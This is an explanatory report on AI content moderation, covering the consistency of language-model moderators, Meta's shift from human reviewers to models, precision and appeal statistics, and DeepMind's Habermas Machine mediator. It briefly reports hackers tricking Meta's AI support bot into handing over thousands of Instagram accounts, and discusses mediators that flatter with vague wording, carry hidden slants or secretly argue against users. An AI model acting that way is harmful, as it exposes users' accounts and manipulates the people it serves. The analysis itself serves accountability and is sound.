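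On a yes-or-no question with a right answer, two models disagree only when exactly one of them is wrong, so the maximum possible disagreement falls as models become more accurate. If each is wrong on a share $e$ of posts, they can disagree on at most $2e$. Two models that are each right 99% of the time can therefore disagree on at most 2% of posts. The published detector was right on 83% of posts similar to its training data, but on only 58 to 68% of posts in the other three collections, which the researchers had chosen partly because they were difficult. Today's large models are probably much better at this task than the 2024 detector, so Gomez and colleagues' percentages should not be applied to them directly.

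The copies disagreed most on posts that had divided human annotators, as one would expect if those posts were ambiguous. But they also gave conflicting verdicts on posts that all the annotators had agreed on, where the inconsistency came from the models rather than the posts.

Reddit can avoid one kind of randomness fairly easily. A language model assigns probabilities to possible answers, and the software can either pick the most likely one or draw one at random. If the probability of "remove" is 60% and the software draws at random, two identical posts will get different verdicts 48% of the time. Always picking the most likely answer nearly eliminates this inconsistency, but that answer can still be wrong.

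Model updates are harder to avoid. A community might test its rule in August and find in December that a new version of the model interprets the same wording differently. Reddit could catch this by keeping a set of each community's old posts, running them through every new version and showing moderators which decisions changed.

### Who is speaking, and about whom

Inconsistency is worse when it falls mainly on particular groups. In *Who Speaks Matters*, Malik, Sharma and colleagues (2025) added clues about the speaker's ethnicity to text and checked whether language models changed their verdicts on hate speech. The 2024 preprint describes tests on four models, using explicit clues that name the ethnicity and implicit ones such as dialect. Both kinds changed some verdicts, and the rate varied with the ethnicity. Larger models changed their verdicts less often, which is a reason to expect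 current ones to do better.

A model can be right to change its verdict when the speaker changes, because who is speaking can affect what a sentence means. Members of a minority sometimes use a slur for their own group affectionately, and Gomez and colleagues cite earlier research in which automated moderation penalised such language in LGBTQ discussions. But a model makes an error if it labels a complaint about a recipe "hateful" when somebody rewrites it in another dialect.

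In Fasching and Lelkes' experiment, the same hostile phrases also scored differently depending on their target, averaging 0.82 for sexual orientation, 0.79 for race, 0.56 for groups defined by education and 0.50 for interest groups such as animal rights activists. Some of this difference is reasonable for a hate speech rule, because such rules usually protect particular characteristics. But many forums ban insults against anyone, and a model that applied the same pattern to that rule would protect people without degrees less well than others, which the moderators probably never intended.

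Retraining also affected groups unequally. Retrained copies of Gomez and colleagues' main detector gave conflicting results on about 35% of anti-LGBTQ posts and 30% of posts attacking women or men. Copies of the second detector gave conflicting results more than twice as often on racist posts as on posts attacking women or men.

These experiments have focused less on differences between languages. Fasching and Lelkes tested only English, but they cite earlier research in which ChatGPT detected hate speech poorly in English and even worse in other languages. A community with members from several countries would therefore benefit from running a separate preview for each language. A rule that works in English may produce more missed violations, more wrongful removals or both in Hindi, and an average over all posts would hide this if most were in English.

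### Human moderators disagree too

The best defence of AI moderation is that human moderation is also inconsistent. In the study of Reddit moderation logs described earlier, human moderators contradicted one another in about one case in seven, so Rules Hub could not agree with all of them.

The difference between that one in seven, or 14%, and the 8.3% disagreement between copies of a detector does not show that the models are more consistent. The moderators' disputes arose only when somebody looked at a decision again, while the copies all judged every post in a fixed collection. Gomez and colleagues' comparison with annotators is fairer because people and models judged the same posts. They found that human disagreement explained only part of the models' disagreement. Fasching and Lelkes are also comparing their systems' results with people's judgements, according to their university's Annenberg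 School for Communication.

In a proper test of Rules Hub, several moderators from one community would judge the same few hundred posts without seeing one another's answers. Reddit could then calculate kappa for each pair of moderators and for the model with each moderator. If the moderators averaged 0.5 with one another, a model that also averaged 0.5 with them would be about as consistent as another member of the team, while one that averaged 0.3 would be adding inconsistency.

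Even a model that passed this test could do a kind of harm that a human team does not. Suppose 50 communities each have a 10% chance of wrongly removing a certain kind of harmless post. If their moderators decide independently, an author who posts in all of them will lose about five posts. If all 50 use the same model with the same rule, about one author in ten will lose every post and the others will lose none. The average error rate is the same, but some authors can no longer publish the post in any of the 50 communities. Gomez and colleagues use the term "algorithmic leviathan" for software that gains this kind of excessive control over what people can say.

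Reddit communities have different rules, so their verdicts would not match so perfectly. A second model would also help. In the example with 100 posts, the software could remove the five posts that both models reject, leave up the 85 that both accept, and send the other ten to a moderator. The models' verdicts are least reliable on those ten. This would not catch mistakes that the models share.

### When communities should differ

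Separate communities exist partly so that each can set its own rules. *AI Rules* (2024), a study of Reddit communities' policies on AI-generated content, found that the number of communities with such rules had almost doubled in a year. These rules were more common in large communities and in those about art or celebrities, and less common in those that offer social support. An AI-generated picture might be a nuisance on a forum for painters and harmless on a forum for people recovering from surgery, so Rules Hub would be working properly if it removed the picture from the first and kept it on the second.

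A community may legitimately choose a rule that others think is bad. In October 2026, the moderators of r/opensource banned AI projects and added further rules that also shut out solo maintainers and people who do not speak English, according to *r/opensource bans AI projects, and solo devs go down with them* (Zorz, 2026). Critics can object to this effect, but a model that enforced the rules as written would not be acting arbitrarily. Their disagreement is with the moderators, who can explain their reasons and change the rules.

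Variation in moderation is arbitrary when nobody responsible for the rule could give a reason for it. Random seeds, personality types in the prompt and updates that the moderators did not know about are not reasons to remove a post. A volunteer who removes a joke on Monday and leaves up an identical one on Tuesday because she is in a better mood is arbitrary by the same standard, although she can at least notice the mistake when somebody points it out.

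Gomez and colleagues similarly object to the randomness of the disagreement rather than its size, and write that even 34% would be acceptable if clear differences in reasoning explained it. A rule's "intent" is hard for software to enforce because a community's moderators may not agree on what it is. If two of them look at a preview and disagree about whether the idiot remark breaks the civility rule, a better model will not help until they decide what the rule means.

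## Meta's replacement of human moderators with AI

Meta writes one set of rules for the billions of people on Facebook and Instagram. For years it paid large teams of reviewers, many employed by contractors, to decide the cases its software could not. In 2026 it gave much of that work to language models. Meta reports that the models make fewer mistakes than people, while some of its employees say the change has gone badly.

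### From contractors to language models

Meta has long used simpler kinds of AI in moderation. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate that, of the Islamic State and al-Qaeda material Facebook removed, AI flagged 99% before any person saw it. York and McSherry (2026) cite his testimony in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, an article for the digital rights group EFF (the Electronic Frontier Foundation). In 2026, AI also took over much of the next stage, judging the posts that software had passed on to people.

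In December 2025, Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) described a test in which language models were better than both its existing software and its human reviewers at spotting accounts that impersonated celebrities. Meta expected to need less human review over the next few years.

On 19 March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that it would use AI systems to moderate content across its apps and rely less on outside vendors. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture as one of those vendors. Meta promised to switch only where the new systems consistently did better than its current methods. People would still make the riskiest decisions, such as those on appeals against disabled accounts.

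The change happened faster than "the next few years" suggested. In June, the Financial Times reported that language models were already handling half of the review tasks that people used to do. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) adds that this share was due to reach 90% for certain types of content by the end of the year.

This target is a share of tasks, which The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026) also limits to specific formats. Some reports applied it too broadly. The headline of *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) applies the figure to staff, and the text applies it to nearly all decisions about posts and ads.

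The models learned partly from human reviewers' decisions on appeals, according to heise online. Meta reportedly began with Google's Gemini and then told employees to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. Switching models can change moderation decisions even when the rules stay the same, because different models often classify the same post differently.

In May, Meta cut 8,000 jobs, including some on the integrity teams that deal with abuse and deception, according to APC's *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*. Sources told the Financial Times that Meta was automating moderation mainly to help pay for its investments in AI, which Meta denies. The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%*, which draws on a Reuters investigation, reports that Meta explored shrinking many teams elsewhere in the company by 60% and handing their work to AI agents. Meta gave up the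 most aggressive part of the plan when the technology fell short.

### What employees say

On 25 November, The Guardian published complaints from Meta employees that the AI systems miss nuance, particularly outside English, and remove posts that break no rule. One employee said that getting help with a complicated case was now much harder, even for somebody who knew people at Meta. Another had tried to contact certain teams about a problem and found that the teams no longer existed.

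The employees described the remaining staff as "skeleton teams", but summaries of the article differ on how small the teams are. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (bdnews24.com, 2026) reports that layoffs cut some groups by half or two-thirds. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that some teams still have half or two-thirds of their former staff.

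These employees can see things that outsiders cannot. Their complaints also match criticism the Financial Times had heard inside Meta five months earlier, that the rollout was too fast and the company lacked good ways to measure the results. But the employees are anonymous, many of their colleagues have lost their jobs, and they gave no error rates. Meta replied that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans "when enforcing against violating content" and found 10% more violations. It had given the same two numbers in June and July, so the figures probably came from the same tests each time.

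### What counts as a mistake

Suppose users publish 1,000,000 posts and 1% of them break a rule. A moderation system catches 90% of the violations and wrongly flags 0.5% of the other posts.

| | Breaks a rule | Breaks no rule |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | 9,000 | 4,950 |
| Left up | 1,000 | 985,050 |

The system wrongly removes only one in 200 harmless posts, but more than a third of its removals are mistakes. This is because there are 99 harmless posts for every violation.

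Suppose the table describes human reviewers, and an AI system makes 13% fewer mistakes and finds 10% more violations, so it catches 9,900 of the 10,000. If "mistakes" means only wrongful removals, these fall from 4,950 to about 4,307, and the AI is better in both respects. But if Meta also counts missed violations as mistakes, the total falls from 5,950 to about 5,177. Only 100 of the AI's mistakes are missed violations, so about 5,077 are wrongful removals, slightly more than the reviewers' 4,950.

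Meta's wording fits the first definition better. But the two percentages are consistent with the system removing either fewer or more harmless posts, and Meta has not published the counts needed to tell which.

An average can also hide a group of users for whom the system got worse. Suppose that 90% of the reviewers' mistakes concern posts in widely used languages and 10% concern posts in other languages. If the AI makes 20% fewer mistakes in the first group and 50% more in the second, its total is

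$$0.9\times0.80+0.1\times1.50=0.87$$

of the human total, which is exactly 13% fewer. The employees' complaint about languages other than English could therefore be true even if Meta's figure is correct.

Meta says its new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before. The 98% figure doesn't measure accuracy in each language, which is worth reporting separately given Meta's record in Arabic. In the second part of its series on automated moderation, EFF cites documents leaked by the whistleblower Frances Haugen, which showed that Meta's terrorism detectors had wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic content 77% of the time. Today's models should do much better than those detectors.

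However, EFF cites a 2025 report by the Center for Democracy and Technology, which found errors in the labelled examples available for languages such as Maghrebi Arabic and Kiswahili, partly because companies had hired few people who spoke these languages. If the labels in a test are wrong, a model that makes the same errors will score well.

The AI's improvement over human reviewers may also depend on the type of case. Most of the early results Meta published in March concern scams, impersonation and sexual solicitation. The AI found twice as much sexual solicitation as review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. If the average improvement was only 13%, the other categories must have improved less. If sexual solicitation accounted for a fifth of the reviewers' mistakes, the other categories together would have improved by only about 1%. This inference is rough because the two figures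 may come from different tests. But it suggests that much of the average improvement may come from categories where violations are fairly easy to define, while the employees are complaining about cases that depend on nuance, particularly in languages other than English.

Finally, it is unclear from the published figures which human reviewers the AI outperformed. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes comparing each system's decisions with those of the company's most experienced reviewers before deployment. Outperforming them would be more impressive than outperforming a contractor who has only seconds to decide.

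### More decisions, more mistakes

A lower error rate reduces the total number of mistakes only if the number of decisions does not grow too much. If the AI makes 13% fewer mistakes per decision and the number of decisions rises by a share $g$, the total number of mistakes rises when

$$0.87\,(1+g)>1,\qquad\text{that is, when } g>0.149.$$

If the AI makes over about 15% more decisions than human reviewers, it will make more mistakes in total, despite its lower error rate. For example, if reviewers make 50,000 mistakes in a million decisions, the AI would make 43,500 in a million but 52,200 in 1.2 million.

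Growth of this size is plausible, since Meta advertises that the systems can add capacity in any language as needed. A larger total is not necessarily bad, because the additional decisions also remove scams and abuse that nobody would otherwise have reviewed. But people who lose harmless posts may gain little from the scams Meta catches elsewhere.

Software can also make many mistakes before anyone notices. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) mentions a bug in late 2025 that briefly more than doubled the number of wrongful removals. A fault in a shared system affects every post it handles, so it can cause many more errors than one reviewer who misunderstands a rule.

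### Meta's published error rates

Meta does publish one regular measure of wrongful removals, which it calls precision:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\text{correct removals}}{\text{all removals}}.$$

In the example above, precision would be 9,000 out of 13,950, or about 65%. Meta's actual precision was much higher in the third quarter of 2025, above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram. By the end of June 2026, it was around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). This means about one in eleven removals was wrong on Facebook, and about one in twelve or thirteen on Instagram.

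These figures suggest that moderation did not collapse in the first months of the rollout, and moderation on Instagram may have improved. However, the figures end well before the November complaints, and they are global averages with no breakdown by language.

Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that people check samples of the removed content and label each item as violating or not. Sometimes two people label an item, and a third resolves any disagreement. The precision measure covers most but not all enforcement actions. It applies to pieces of content, so it does not give an error rate for account bans.

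Precision also leaves out missed violations, so a platform can raise it by removing fewer posts. Suppose the system in the example removed only the posts it was surest about, 4,500 correctly and 500 wrongly. Precision would rise from 65% to 90%, but 5,500 violations would stay up. Social Media Today made this objection to Meta's 2025 figures. Meta had loosened its enforcement that January, and its systems later found a smaller share of bullying and harassment before users reported it.

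Meta measures missed violations by prevalence, an estimate of how often users see content that breaks a rule. On Facebook, the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity fell from 0.10–0.11% in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. Meta attributes the decline to language models that closed gaps in its enforcement. This is probably the best public evidence that the new systems help, because it comes from real use rather than a test.

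Meta was changing how it measures prevalence at about the same time. In March it announced that its next reports would use AI tools for this. Such changes can have a large effect on the reported figures. On Instagram, prevalence in the same category had appeared to rise from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025, and Meta attributed the increase to better training of the people who label the samples. Part of the later fall on Facebook could also be due to a change in measurement.

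Nightingale reports in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'* that Meta counted over 36.5 million wrongful removals on Facebook and over 16.2 million on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025. Together that is about 570,000 a day, though less than 0.1% of everything users posted. Most of the change to language models came later, so the old combination of people and simpler software also made many mistakes.

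### Losing a whole account

Wrongly banning an account can do more harm than wrongly removing a post, because the owner may lose a business. Slashdot summarises the BBC's 2025 reporting on several such bans. One woman lost her dress shop's Instagram profile, which had over 5,000 followers. Meta restored her accounts after the BBC asked about them, but suspended her personal one again five minutes later.

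Another user spent a month appealing his Instagram ban. The BBC understood that a human moderator had checked his case in June and upheld the ban. Instagram restored the account at the end of July and apologised, then banned him again hours after the BBC contacted Meta's press office. His case suggests that human reviewers can't be relied on to catch the software's mistakes.

In July 2026 The New York Times described five more cases, and *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) retells some of them. Camille Hanson and her husband, who live in Portugal, taught English to nearly a million followers. In March, Meta flagged their accounts for deletion, citing fraud and deception. A week later it rejected her appeal and told her she could not request another. According to Notebookcheck's *Instagram*, Meta never identified the post that had caused the problem, so it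 would have been hard for her to defend it.

Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY, lost her accounts over alleged child abuse material after hackers had taken them over. If the hackers posted the material, Meta was right to remove it but wrong to hold Rodney responsible. She sent identity documents and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, but made no progress until the Times intervened.

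Meta replied that its older tools had banned all five accounts. This is a fair defence of the new language models, and the 2025 bans also came before their main rollout. But the older tools were automated too, so this defence does little for the people affected. More than 60,000 users have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and have a person review appeals. The signatures suggest the problem is common, but neither they nor press reports show how common, because people whose bans were justified can also sign and journalists choose striking cases.

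Automated support created a separate risk. In March, Meta widely rolled out an AI support assistant that can take actions such as resetting passwords. In May, hackers tricked the company's support bot into giving them access to other people's Instagram accounts. Hutchinson puts the number of accounts at about 20,000 and Constantin at 34,000.

### Repro Uncensored's count

Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first six months of 2026, about six times the 2025 rate. Other monitors reported a surge in restrictions around political events in Brazil, Turkey, the EU and the US.

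The increase is consistent with the employees' account, but it isn't proof that AI caused more takedowns. The group can record only the takedowns it learns about, and more people may have contacted it as the subject attracted attention. Some of the accounts may have broken Meta's rules. Political events can also lead to more rule-breaking, complaints from opponents and government requests, any of which would increase takedowns under human moderators too. More than two months of the six-month period came before the March announcement.

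If Meta revealed when it introduced the new models for each language and type of content, researchers could check whether takedowns rose first where it introduced the models first. A record of whether a person or a model made each decision would be even more useful. Without it, the accusation of political bias and Meta's denial are equally hard to check. Some employees told The Guardian that opaque AI systems can obscure how the company reached a contentious decision.

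### Who decides an appeal

Constantin writes that Meta's March plan gave AI more power over appeals as well as bans. But in documents from that month, Meta promises that people will make "the final decision on appeals of account disablement". Notebookcheck contrasts this promise with reports from users who got a quick rejection with no explanation. A person in a hurry might still have sent those rejections. Meta could clear this up by stating in each reply whether a person reviewed the case.

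It also matters for interpreting data on appeals. The share of appeals that succeed, or reversal rate, can differ from the share of removals that were wrong. In the example with 4,950 wrongful removals, suppose that 20% of people whose posts were wrongly removed appeal, as do 5% of those whose posts broke a rule. There would then be 990 justified appeals and 450 unjustified ones. Reviewers who got every case right would reverse 69% of the appealed decisions, about twice the 35% error rate among all removals.

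Now suppose a similar model decides the appeals and repeats four in five of the first model's mistakes. It would reverse only 198 decisions, or 14%. This sharp drop in the reversal rate might look like better moderation, even though the original removals were just as bad. The reversal rate is therefore informative only alongside the number of appeals and an independent check of a sample of decisions.

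Meta trained its models partly on the decisions human reviewers made in appeals. If models decided most appeals, Meta would have fewer human corrections to train them on, including examples of new slang or new kinds of satire that the models had misread.

### The Oversight Board's first decision on bans

The Oversight Board, an independent panel of academics, journalists and other public figures, reviews Meta's decisions. On 4 June 2026, it issued its first decision about a disabled account, *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026). The Board agreed with Meta that severe threats of violence against a journalist justified a permanent ban. But it also criticised how Meta bans people in general, drawing on more than 750 public comments and on complaints it had received since 2020, according to the digital rights organisation SMEX.

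Poynter's *A hyperlocal news page falls victim to Facebook’s AI* (2026) quotes Board member Michael McConnell, who wrote that users often cannot appeal the loss of their accounts, or find the process "opaque, impractical or unavailable". According to Notebookcheck, the Board also found that Meta Verified, a paid service that advertises round-the-clock support, gave suspended users no useful help.

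LatestLY's *Meta Oversight Board Criticises Opaque Account Suspension Process* reports that the board recommended that Meta create a page where users can see their violations, penalties and options for appeal, and disclose when AI took part in a decision. With these measures, Hanson would have known what to dispute and whether anyone had read her reply, though they would not have made the original ban less likely.

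Meta does not have to follow the Board's recommendations. It reports that it has committed to implementing, or "exploring the feasibility" of implementing, 80% of the earlier ones, but exploring feasibility is a weak commitment.

Users have also complained to regulators about this problem. Germany's digital services regulator received more than 2,000 complaints in 2025 about all platforms, not only Meta's. The most common complaint was that a platform had restricted an account, content or a service without properly explaining why. EU law gives users further ways to appeal, which are described in the later section on the law.

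### The people who do the reviewing

Anyone arguing for human review has to consider how the work can harm moderators. In the second quarter of 2025, Meta removed more than 20 million posts under its rules on violent and graphic content, according to RMIT's *The Repost* (2026). Software probably caught most of them, but people have had to watch a lot of this material, often for low pay. In 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by American moderators who said the job had given them post-traumatic stress disorder. Harrison Dupré notes that critics have called Sama, Meta's longtime moderation contractor in Kenya, a sweatshop.

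For York and McSherry, the main benefit of automation is that it spares moderators this harm. They add that the people who label material to train the models face a similar problem, so automation moves some of the harm to them. It can also leave them unemployed. RMIT reports that more than 1,000 Kenyan annotators lost their jobs when Meta abruptly ended a contract in February 2026.

EFF argued in 2020 that automated moderation should be temporary. It now accepts that the practice is permanent, but says software should help human moderators, not replace them. It wants companies to disclose when they use automation and regularly audit it for bias, especially in conflict zones and in languages with little training data. It says users should be able to explain the context of a post, and a human should decide their appeals promptly. EFF also wants companies to audit their contractors, and asks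 lawmakers not to pass laws that effectively force platforms to automate.

Meta accepts some of this in principle, since it promises human decisions on banned accounts and continuous checks of its models. The clearest disagreement is over replacing reviewers. The argument that automation protects reviewers from harm is strongest for graphic violence and abuse, where viewing the material injures people and the violation is often obvious. It is much weaker for political speech, which rarely traumatises anyone and is often hard to judge without nuance that employees say the models miss. Meta could automate the review of graphic violence and abuse and keep people reviewing political speech.

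Having people decide appeals would be expensive but, by a rough estimate, feasible. Meta's precision figures and its count of wrongful removals imply at least 490 million removals on the two platforms in the third quarter of 2025. If users appealed 2% of them, Meta would receive 9.8 million appeals. A reviewer working seven hours a day for 60 working days could decide 8,400 appeals at three minutes each. Meta would therefore need about 1,200 reviewers, or about 3,900 if each appeal took ten minutes. The 2% appeal rate is a guess, and covering every language would require more reviewers.

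EFF's condition that humans decide appeals would still expose reviewers to some of the graphic material that automation was supposed to spare them. If users also appealed 2% of the 20 million graphic posts removed in a quarter, reviewers would have to judge 400,000 of them. Meta could reduce the harm by blurring images, limiting each person's hours on such cases and paying for psychological care, but these measures would use up some of the money it saves by automating.

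## The Habermas Machine and AI mediation of disputes

A moderator decides whether a post stays up, while a mediator looks for something both sides of an argument can accept. The best-tested AI mediator is the Habermas Machine, built by Google DeepMind. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that people will agree if they deliberate rationally under ideal conditions. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments that tested the machine with 5,734 people in the UK. The machine only proposes statements, which people are free to reject, but the American Arbitration Association has since introduced an AI tool that drafts binding decisions.

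### Opinions, drafts and votes

Suppose five people consider whether to lower the voting age to 16, one of the questions in the experiments. They never talk to one another, and the process takes about 15 minutes.

1. Each person privately writes a short opinion, usually with reasons.
2. A language model reads the five opinions and drafts a set of possible group statements, for example 32 of them.
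3. A second model, called the reward model, uses each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule combines the five predicted rankings and selects the statements that the group will see.
5. The five people rank those statements themselves, and the same voting rule picks a winner.
6. Each person privately criticises the winner. The system then writes and selects new drafts, using the criticisms, the original opinions and the winning statement, and the group votes again.
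7. Each person chooses between the first winner and the revised one.

The group therefore votes only on drafts that have already won a simulated election. DeepMind trained the reward model on rankings from earlier participants. With this training, an old and fairly small model did better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger model that had received only a prompt. When the researchers removed parts of the system, they found that the simulated election mattered most for how strongly people endorsed the statements.

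### How the majority wins

Say the group has three statements to rank. Statement A would lower the voting age to 16 for all elections, B would do so for local elections only, and C would keep it at 18. Three people rank them A, B, C, and the other two rank them C, B, A.

Statement A beats statement B by three votes to two, and it beats statement C by the same margin. The Schulze method, a voting rule that the machine can use, always picks a statement that beats every other one head to head. A therefore wins, even though two of the five people rank it last and nobody ranks B last.

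The rule satisfies independence of clones, which means that near-identical drafts do not split the vote. If the model wrote three versions of A and the group counted only first choices, each of A's supporters might prefer a different version, and C would then win with two votes.

Rankings leave out how strongly people feel. Suppose the five people rated the statements from 1 to 7 instead.

| Statement | Each of the three | Each of the two | Total |
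|---|---|---|---|
| A: 16 for all elections | 7 | 1 | 23 |
| B: 16 for local elections | 6 | 5 | 28 |
| C: keep 18 | 1 | 7 | 17 |

B now wins easily, because the majority likes it almost as much as A. B also wins under a rule that counts only the least satisfied person's rating. DeepMind's earlier work explored both kinds of rule. But people can gain by exaggerating their ratings. If the three people said they rated B at 4 instead of 6, its total would fall to 22 and A would win. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, give this as one reason to prefer rankings. Another is that one person's 6 may not mean the same as someone else's.

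The criticism round is meant to help the two people who lost. One of them might write that 16-year-olds have not learned how Parliament works. The model could then draft a fourth statement, D, which proposes lowering the voting age once schools teach the subject. If the majority likes D at least as much as A, D can win, and the minority gets something it asked for.

However, the second vote uses the same rule as the first. If all three majority members dislike the condition about schools and a draft without it is available, that draft will win again. Criticism can lead to a better option that nobody had thought of, but the majority can still reject any concession it opposes.

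### What the experiments found

To compare the machine with people, the researchers put 439 participants into 75 groups and randomly made one member of each group the mediator. The human mediators received training and could earn a generous bonus for each winning statement. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56% of the time, a modest lead over amateurs. The test didn't include professional mediators. The machine took seconds, while the humans needed several minutes.

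The Habermas Machine's statements were also about 20% longer, and length affected people's ratings, but people still agreed with its statements more after the researchers adjusted for length. A separate panel of 155 people found them clearer and more informative. According to the paper's summary, outside judges also rated them higher for perceived fairness. This seems to mean that the statements read less like the writer's own opinion, because the judges saw no significant difference in whether a statement fairly summarised the opinions or included the minority view.

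Participants preferred the revised statement to the first one 64% to 68% of the time across three rounds of data collection. People might like whatever they have put more work into, so the researchers ran another test in which everybody wrote criticisms but the machine left some of them out. People ranked the statements that used the criticisms above those that did not.

The discussions also changed opinions. The researchers measured a group's agreement as the difference between the percentages on each side, so a three-to-two split scores 20 points and a four-to-one split scores 60. Agreement rose by about eight points on average, the equivalent of one person changing sides in one group out of five. In the first round of data collection, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

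Agreement did not rise in 75 groups whose members only read and rated one another's opinions, so the mediation itself seems to have helped. But Tessler and colleagues found a similar convergence when a human mediator's statement beat the machine's. The benefit may therefore come from having any mediator write a good statement. Participants gave their final opinions straight after the session, so it is unclear how long the changes lasted.

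### How much weight the minority got

To measure the minority's influence, the researchers used another model to place each opinion and group statement on a scale from "disagree" to "agree". If $M$ is the majority's average position and $m$ is the minority's, the position of the group statement is approximately

$$g = w\,m + (1-w)\,M,$$

where $w$ is the minority's weight. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and the first statements gave them a weight of 0.29, exactly their share. After the criticism round it was 0.36. This suggests that the minority used its criticisms to win concessions, as the designers had hoped.

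The measure is fairly rough. Positions on the scale explained only about 41% of the variation in how strongly participants said they agreed or disagreed. The measure also shows which way a statement leans, but not whether it includes the minority's best argument.

Although the revised statements gave the minority more influence over the text, people's opinions moved toward the majority more often than toward the minority. Among discussions that began with a disagreement, the majority grew in 29 to 32% and the minority grew in 20 to 26%. The researchers see the cases where the minority grew as evidence that the machine did not simply favor the majority. That interpretation is reasonable, but the results are also compatible with some pressure to conform.

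### From five people to a thousand

The experiments used groups of about five, and much of the later work concerns larger ones. In the 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten. The machine would write a statement for each table, combine those statements in clusters of ten, and then combine the ten results into one. Residents could inspect the statements at every level, which would be much easier than checking one statement based on a thousand opinions. The team warns that a single large group might get a bland statement, or one that includes opinions nobody expressed.

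The arrangement of the tables could be a problem. If a simple majority decided every stage, a faction would need six people at a table, six tables in a cluster and six clusters. That is

$$6\times6\times6=216$$

people, so fewer than 22% of the residents could control the result if somebody seated them carefully. If 216 such people were seated at random, they would have six or more places at only about one table in a hundred. The Habermas Machine does not follow the majority this strictly, but whoever runs a large consultation should still assign the tables by lot and be able to prove it.

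Errors by the reward model can also change which draft wins. In the example above, if the model misclassified one of A's supporters as a supporter of C, C would win the simulated election by three votes to two. If the group then saw only the top draft, it would never see A. Tessler and colleagues note that language models may predict preferences less accurately for people who write in non-standard English or other languages. They propose letting participants see and correct the model's predictions.

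AI can combine hundreds or thousands of opinions, but people still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. *Habermolt* (2026) identifies this as another limit and explores having AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. The reward model already does a little of this when it votes in the simulated election. A representative would do much more, and if it misunderstood someone's views, that person might not be there to object.

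Critics have also questioned whether agreement is the right goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes Volpe's argument that the machine is based on a misreading of Habermas, who did not think that deliberation should be organised to produce consensus. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should support the human relationships in democratic participation. The machine's participants never meet, so they have little chance to form such relationships.

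The designers reply that people can endorse a statement that does not fully match their own view because they think the process was fair. A group statement can also describe remaining disagreement. They accept that people may lose something by not meeting, but consider it an open question whether a good proposal requires trust and empathy.

### Ways a mediator could mislead a group

The framing of a compromise can steer people. Two statements might recommend the same asylum policy, but one could begin with the safety of refugees and the other with the shortage of housing. DeepMind measured something similar in an online citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to match the UK population. Separate groups discussed the same nine questions, and on five of them opinion moved in the same direction across the groups. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from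 39% to 51%, and support for reducing the number of prisoners rose from 60% to 75%. The evidence was weaker for shifts towards a higher minimum wage, net zero emissions and more national pride, and views on Brexit did not change.

Four of these five shifts were towards positions that are more common on the left. A left-leaning model could have caused them, but so could honest discussion. Tessler and colleagues checked whether groups that received more statements leaning towards "agree" also had more members who moved that way, and found no significant link. The estimated slope was 0.11, with a 95% interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.25, so some effect is still possible. Comparing groups can't reveal a slant that was the same in all of them. The test also wouldn't detect a difference in emphasis between two statements with the same position, so it measured framing only partly.

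Flattery is a risk because DeepMind trained the machine to produce statements that people would endorse. Everyone receives the same text, so the machine can't tell each side something different, but it could use wording vague enough for both sides to think they had won. The outside judges found the statements informative, which is some evidence against this, but the published experiments did not measure it directly. Researchers could do so by asking each participant what the statement commits the group to and checking whether supporters and opponents give the same answer.

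False balance on matters of fact is easier to predict. Suppose members of the cooking forum disagree about home-made garlic oil. Three think it keeps for a month in the cupboard, and two think it must go in the fridge and be used within days. A statement recommending two weeks in a cool cupboard might get broad support but could give someone botulism. Giving the minority extra weight would help here because the minority is right, but it would do harm if the majority were right.

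The machine does not check facts, and the designers acknowledge that ill-informed opinions may produce an ill-informed statement. They did not measure how often this happens. The citizens' assembly left out the usual stage in which experts give evidence, and the researchers chose the questions to avoid harmful discussions. They reply that other democratic processes have the same weakness, and that the machine should be part of a larger process that includes expert testimony. In 2026 they also proposed having an AI answer participants' factual questions and letting participants attach notes to one another's claims. They warn that such help could turn into "cooking the books" if it silenced minority views.

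The last risk is that whoever configures the mediator has a hidden preference. The voting rule is fairly easy to inspect, and Tessler and colleagues call it a transparent way to control how much weight different views get. The choice of drafts is harder to see. In the example, someone who preferred B would only need to stop A from reaching the group, and B would then beat C by three votes to two in an honest election. Palomo Hernández argues, in work that *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* also describes, that even an operator with no such intention has to make choices that favour some outcomes.

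DeepMind's experiments did not include a mediator with secret instructions, so they cannot show how much one could change a group's opinions. The experiment in which a chatbot secretly argued against its users' views on basic income found a very small effect, but a group's own statement might carry more authority than a chatbot's passing remarks. A direct test would randomly assign groups to a neutral mediator or to one of two mediators with opposite hidden slants, then compare opinions afterwards. Participants could consent in advance without knowing which mediator they would get. The experiment would also help settle the question about framing.

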